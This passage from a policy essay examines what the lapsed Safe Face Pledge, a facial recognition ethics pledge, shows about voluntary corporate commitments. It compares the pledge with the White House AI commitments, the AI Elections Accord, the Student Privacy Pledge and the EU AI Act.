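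The organisers had limited capacity to run the pledge. The League had no outside funding until the Ford Foundation gave it a grant in May 2019, five months after the launch. Buolamwini ran it unpaid while working on her doctorate, and it had only five full-time staff in the summer of 2021. The pledge had also lost an institutional supporter, MIT's Center for Civic Media, which Ethan Zuckerman decided to close after learning that the Media Lab's director had sought money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein despite knowing of Epstein's links to sex trafficking. Recruiting vendors and reading their compliance statements takes staff time, and such a small organisation had to choose how to use it.

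Low take-up is the best supported of these explanations, because one of the organisers described it to Congress. It also makes the others more likely, since a pledge with dozens of signatories would have been easier to fund and harder to abandon in favour of legislation.

The text of the pledge is still online under the heading "Safe Face Pledge Inactive". The notice does not say whether Yoti, Simprints and Robbie.AI remained bound by what they had signed.

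## What the pledge is taken to show about voluntary commitments

Buolamwini herself made the fullest argument about what the Safe Face Pledge shows about voluntary commitments. She presented it to Congress in May 2019, while the pledge was still open for signature.

### From refusals to a moratorium

Buolamwini argued that the pledge had asked vendors only for "the most basic measures" for treating people ethically, under four headings that "should be uncontroversial". Because so few signed, she concluded that vendors were unwilling to regulate themselves in any meaningful way. She asked Congress to halt police use of facial analysis until regulations developed with the affected communities were in place. She also based this request on the evidence of bias and on police misuse.

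She then used the pledge's four headings to organise her proposals for law.

| Heading | What the pledge asked of vendors | What the League asked of government |
|---|---|---|
| Human life, dignity and rights | Refuse sales for lethal targeting, secret government use and unauthorised policing | Halt face surveillance until legal limits exist, and require opt-in consent in consumer products and online platforms |
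| Harmful bias | Test for bias, help outside researchers and enter benchmarks | Make those steps compulsory, and protect researchers who test products from prosecution under computer crime law |
| Transparency | Publish who buys the technology, how it works and how it performs | Forbid secret tracking, and require disclosure and consent where the technology affects jobs, education, housing or health |
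| Business practices | Write the limits into contracts, consult communities and publish a compliance statement | Have regulators treat failures as unfair or deceptive practices, and keep unproven tools out of decisions on jobs, credit, housing and health care |

The commitment on bias changed least, since most of its steps became requirements. The demand for consent was new and extended to private uses that the pledge had not covered. The Brooklyn tenants, for example, would have had to agree before their landlord could scan their faces. The League's recommendations omit the ban on lethal targeting, and none of them deals with armies or weapons.

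In October 2019, Buolamwini asked Massachusetts legislators for a broader moratorium that would cover every part of government (*Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538*, 2019).

One weakness in Buolamwini's inference is that the clauses under the four headings were controversial, even if the headings themselves were not. A vendor could value human dignity and still refuse to turn away nearly every American police force. The organisers also offered the pledge as a single package, so we can't tell from a refusal which clause a vendor objected to. A milder pledge might have attracted more signatures. The refusals are also not evidence for her accusation that police agencies resisted self-regulation, because the pledge was for vendors.

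An earlier attempt at voluntary rules suggests that the pledge's drafting was not solely to blame for its failure. In 2014, the US Commerce Department brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. Unlike with the pledge, the companies helped to draft the terms. The Intercept (2015) reported that all nine advocates who had taken part throughout walked out after a dozen meetings. Alvaro Bedoya, who then ran the Georgetown Center, blamed industry lobbyists. According to Fortune (2016), the advocates objected that companies would not accept even basic limits on use. The industry finished the guidelines without them, and a trade association praised the result for balancing consumer protection with innovation.

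So companies resisted limits on use both when they helped write the rules and when outsiders wrote them. But these are only two cases, involving one technology in one country, and the account of the first comes mostly from the side that left. They can't support a general claim that voluntary commitments fail.

Congress had the narrower task of deciding whether voluntary action was already protecting people from police misuse of this technology. It mattered a great deal to that decision that prominent vendors had rejected the pledge's limits. There was also little law to fall back on. Fidler and Hurwitz observe in *An Overview of Facial Recognition Technology Regulation in the United States* that American law on technology and privacy relies extensively on self-regulation. Such a system may offer no other protection when a company declines to regulate itself.

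### Restricting the seller or the buyer

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised a different doubt when the pledge launched. Stanford CIS's *Privacy groups urge tech firms to sign Safe Face Pledge* quotes his comments from the press coverage. He argued that without broad regulation, other companies would replace those that refused to sell. He thought campaigners should put more effort into controlling what government agencies do. "We can’t ask technology companies to make it all go away," he said. Calo received funding from Microsoft, one of the vendors the organisers were urging to sign, but his argument doesn't depend on who funds him.

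Harris (2024) gave the US Senate an example of this kind of substitution from his time at Facebook. In 2018, the company reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in favour of posts from friends and family. TikTok met the demand for viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram later competed to win users back with similar short videos. Harris concluded that voluntary self-regulation is "a myth". His example is a single case from a consumer market, where users can switch apps in seconds. A police force that loses its supplier has to find and pay for another, so a vendor's refusal might at least delay the force. But if several vendors sell software of similar quality, the delay won't be long.

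Laura Moy's reason for approaching vendors was that they often know best who is using their tools and for what. That reason still holds despite Calo's objection, and it supports requiring vendors to report what they know. It is a much weaker reason to think that a vendor's refusal will stop a determined buyer.

The pledge's clause on policing required a vendor to wait for a legislature's decision, so the organisers, like Calo, wanted elected bodies to control the police. They disagreed with Calo about how much to ask of vendors in the meantime. By May 2019, the League was asking Congress for the kind of rule Calo preferred, one that would bind police forces whichever company they bought from.

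Rules for agencies need enforcement too. In 2023, the League began collecting travellers' reports of face scans by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports. The TSA's written policy let passengers decline the scans. Buolamwini (2024), in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that in preliminary results, over 95% of respondents said officers had not asked whether they wanted to take part. The League gathered these responses through a campaign that told people about their right to opt out, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Even so, the responses suggest that an agency can publish a sensible rule and not follow it in practice.

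### Few others cite the pledge as a lesson

Hardly anyone besides Buolamwini has used the Safe Face Pledge as evidence about self-regulation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a paper on testing AI separately for different groups of people, lists the pledge in its references. HKS Spotlight's case study of Gender Shades mentions that the project encouraged companies to sign it. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) profiles the League and describes a later proposal for a federal office that would sort uses of facial recognition by risk and forbid the worst.

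*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) criticizes self-regulation using examples other than the pledge, including Google's advisory board on AI and a report on facial recognition from Axon. It warns of "ethics washing", in which an initiative looks useful but distracts people from more serious problems. That criticism is hard to apply to the large vendors in this case, because they refused to sign the pledge and so could not use it to deflect criticism.

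Buolamwini's later remarks are more general. In a 2023 interview with The Markup, she called for "legislation that goes beyond voluntary company commitments" while discussing President Biden's executive order on AI, but did not mention the pledge. Her memoir similarly warns about relying on the industry's goodwill. The pledge's reputation as a lesson therefore comes mainly from testimony by one of its organisers, who already wanted legislation before she launched it.

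### Companies that sign and fall short

The refusals say nothing about how often companies keep such promises once they make them. Later commitments with more signatories provide some evidence.

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. Five of them, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook), were among the eight that the League had publicly urged to sign the Safe Face Pledge. These companies were willing to make public promises about AI. The White House had more influence than two small advocacy organisations, and it asked for less, since its commitments did not require companies to refuse any class of customer.

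*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

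The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The five companies the League had approached publicly scored between 53.3% and 76.7%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

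The worst results were on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its figures for individual companies imply 17%.)

The scores measure disclosure fairly well but conduct only roughly. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's publications, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements private. Other scores are probably too high. Companies got credit for labelling AI-generated audio and images even if they made no models that produce them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms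 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments use precise wording and require companies to report on compliance, for example after six months. The organisers of the Safe Face Pledge had set the same deadline in 2018. Three companies signed their pledge, while sixteen signed the White House commitments, which were less specific. It is plausible that companies sign more readily when a promise is vague and requires little of them. These two cases are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it.

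The 27 signatories of the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, promised to combat deceptive AI-generated content about elections. One of their eight commitments was to be transparent with the public. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published by the Brennan Center, a non-profit law and policy institute, examined what the companies had said about their progress on three occasions. When US senator Mark Warner wrote to them, 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports covered about two thirds of the commitments.

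The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, so its review measures how willing they were to report on their own conduct. It could hardly have done more, because the accord gave outsiders no right to conduct audits. The Safe Face Pledge, which named no auditor and set no penalty, would have had much the same problem if the large vendors had signed. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for audits supervised by independent experts.

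About twice as many companies replied to the senator as to the Brennan Center. The senator and the center made their requests at different times and asked for different things, which may explain some of the gap. Companies may also take a promise more seriously when the person asking about it can write laws.

### Retiring a pledge after the law catches up

A pledge can also end because other rules have replaced it. The Student Privacy Pledge, which the Future of Privacy Forum and a software industry association started in 2014, committed education technology companies to protecting pupils' data. More than 400 companies signed. The Forum retired the pledge in 2025, as *Edtech’s ‘Privacy Pledge’ Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reported. The organisers said that state laws now demanded more than the pledge did, and at least 40 states had passed such laws. John Verdi of the Forum added that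 the pledge was not designed for AI and that starting afresh made more sense.

GoGuardian, a signatory that sells software for monitoring students, said the pledge's retirement would not affect its practices and that it would remove references to the pledge from its website. Critics were more concerned, and Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at the Georgetown Center, had warned that states' guidance on AI in schools ignored police use of the technology to monitor and discipline students.

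The organisers' explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the Student Privacy Pledge led to the state laws, because public concern about children's data could have produced both the pledge and the laws. The Safe Face Pledge, by contrast, ended with three signatories and without the kind of federal law its organisers had asked for.

### Trying out a rule before making it law

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they let companies test a rule before a legislature makes it compulsory. Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, makes this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance, and bad ones can block useful products. If companies follow a practice voluntarily, lawmakers can see whether it works. Wildeford gives the example of early airlines, which adopted safety standards through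 industry associations before American regulators built on them.

Voluntary practice can also matter in court. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so a common precaution can become the standard for everyone.

Wildeford also acknowledges that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, and that a company that keeps a costly promise may lose business to one that doesn't. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a good first step but will probably have to become binding.

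The Safe Face Pledge could not have been much of a test of voluntary commitments. Testing whether vendors can operate under a ban on unauthorised police sales requires a vendor that would otherwise make those sales, and none of the three signatories is known to have been one. Three small companies also do not establish an industry standard for a court to apply. A vendor accused of negligence could even point out that most of its competitors had rejected the pledge's limits.

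The timing also makes it less likely that the pledge directly influenced the first bans. San Francisco banned police use in May 2019, a month before the first compliance statements were due. Buolamwini told Massachusetts legislators that Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had followed by October. These bans went further than the pledge's clause on policing. That year California also passed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, which has since expired.

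The European Union's AI Act contains the closest match to the pledge's clause on policing. Buolamwini praised the Act in her interview with The Markup for setting clear red lines. In 2023, before the text was final, she described it as keeping live facial recognition out of public spaces, but the final version contains exceptions. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Police may use those exceptions only where national law allows it, so the Act, like the pledge, makes police use depend on a legislature's explicit permission. But the prohibition does not cover searches of recorded footage, such as comparing robbery footage with mugshots, which the pledge's clause did restrict.

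This resemblance does not prove that the pledge influenced the Act. The idea that legislators should authorise police use was already circulating by 2016, when the Georgetown Center published its model legislation, so the organisers may have based their pledge on a proposal for law. The pledge's ban on lethal targeting has no equivalent in the Act, which does not apply to military uses.
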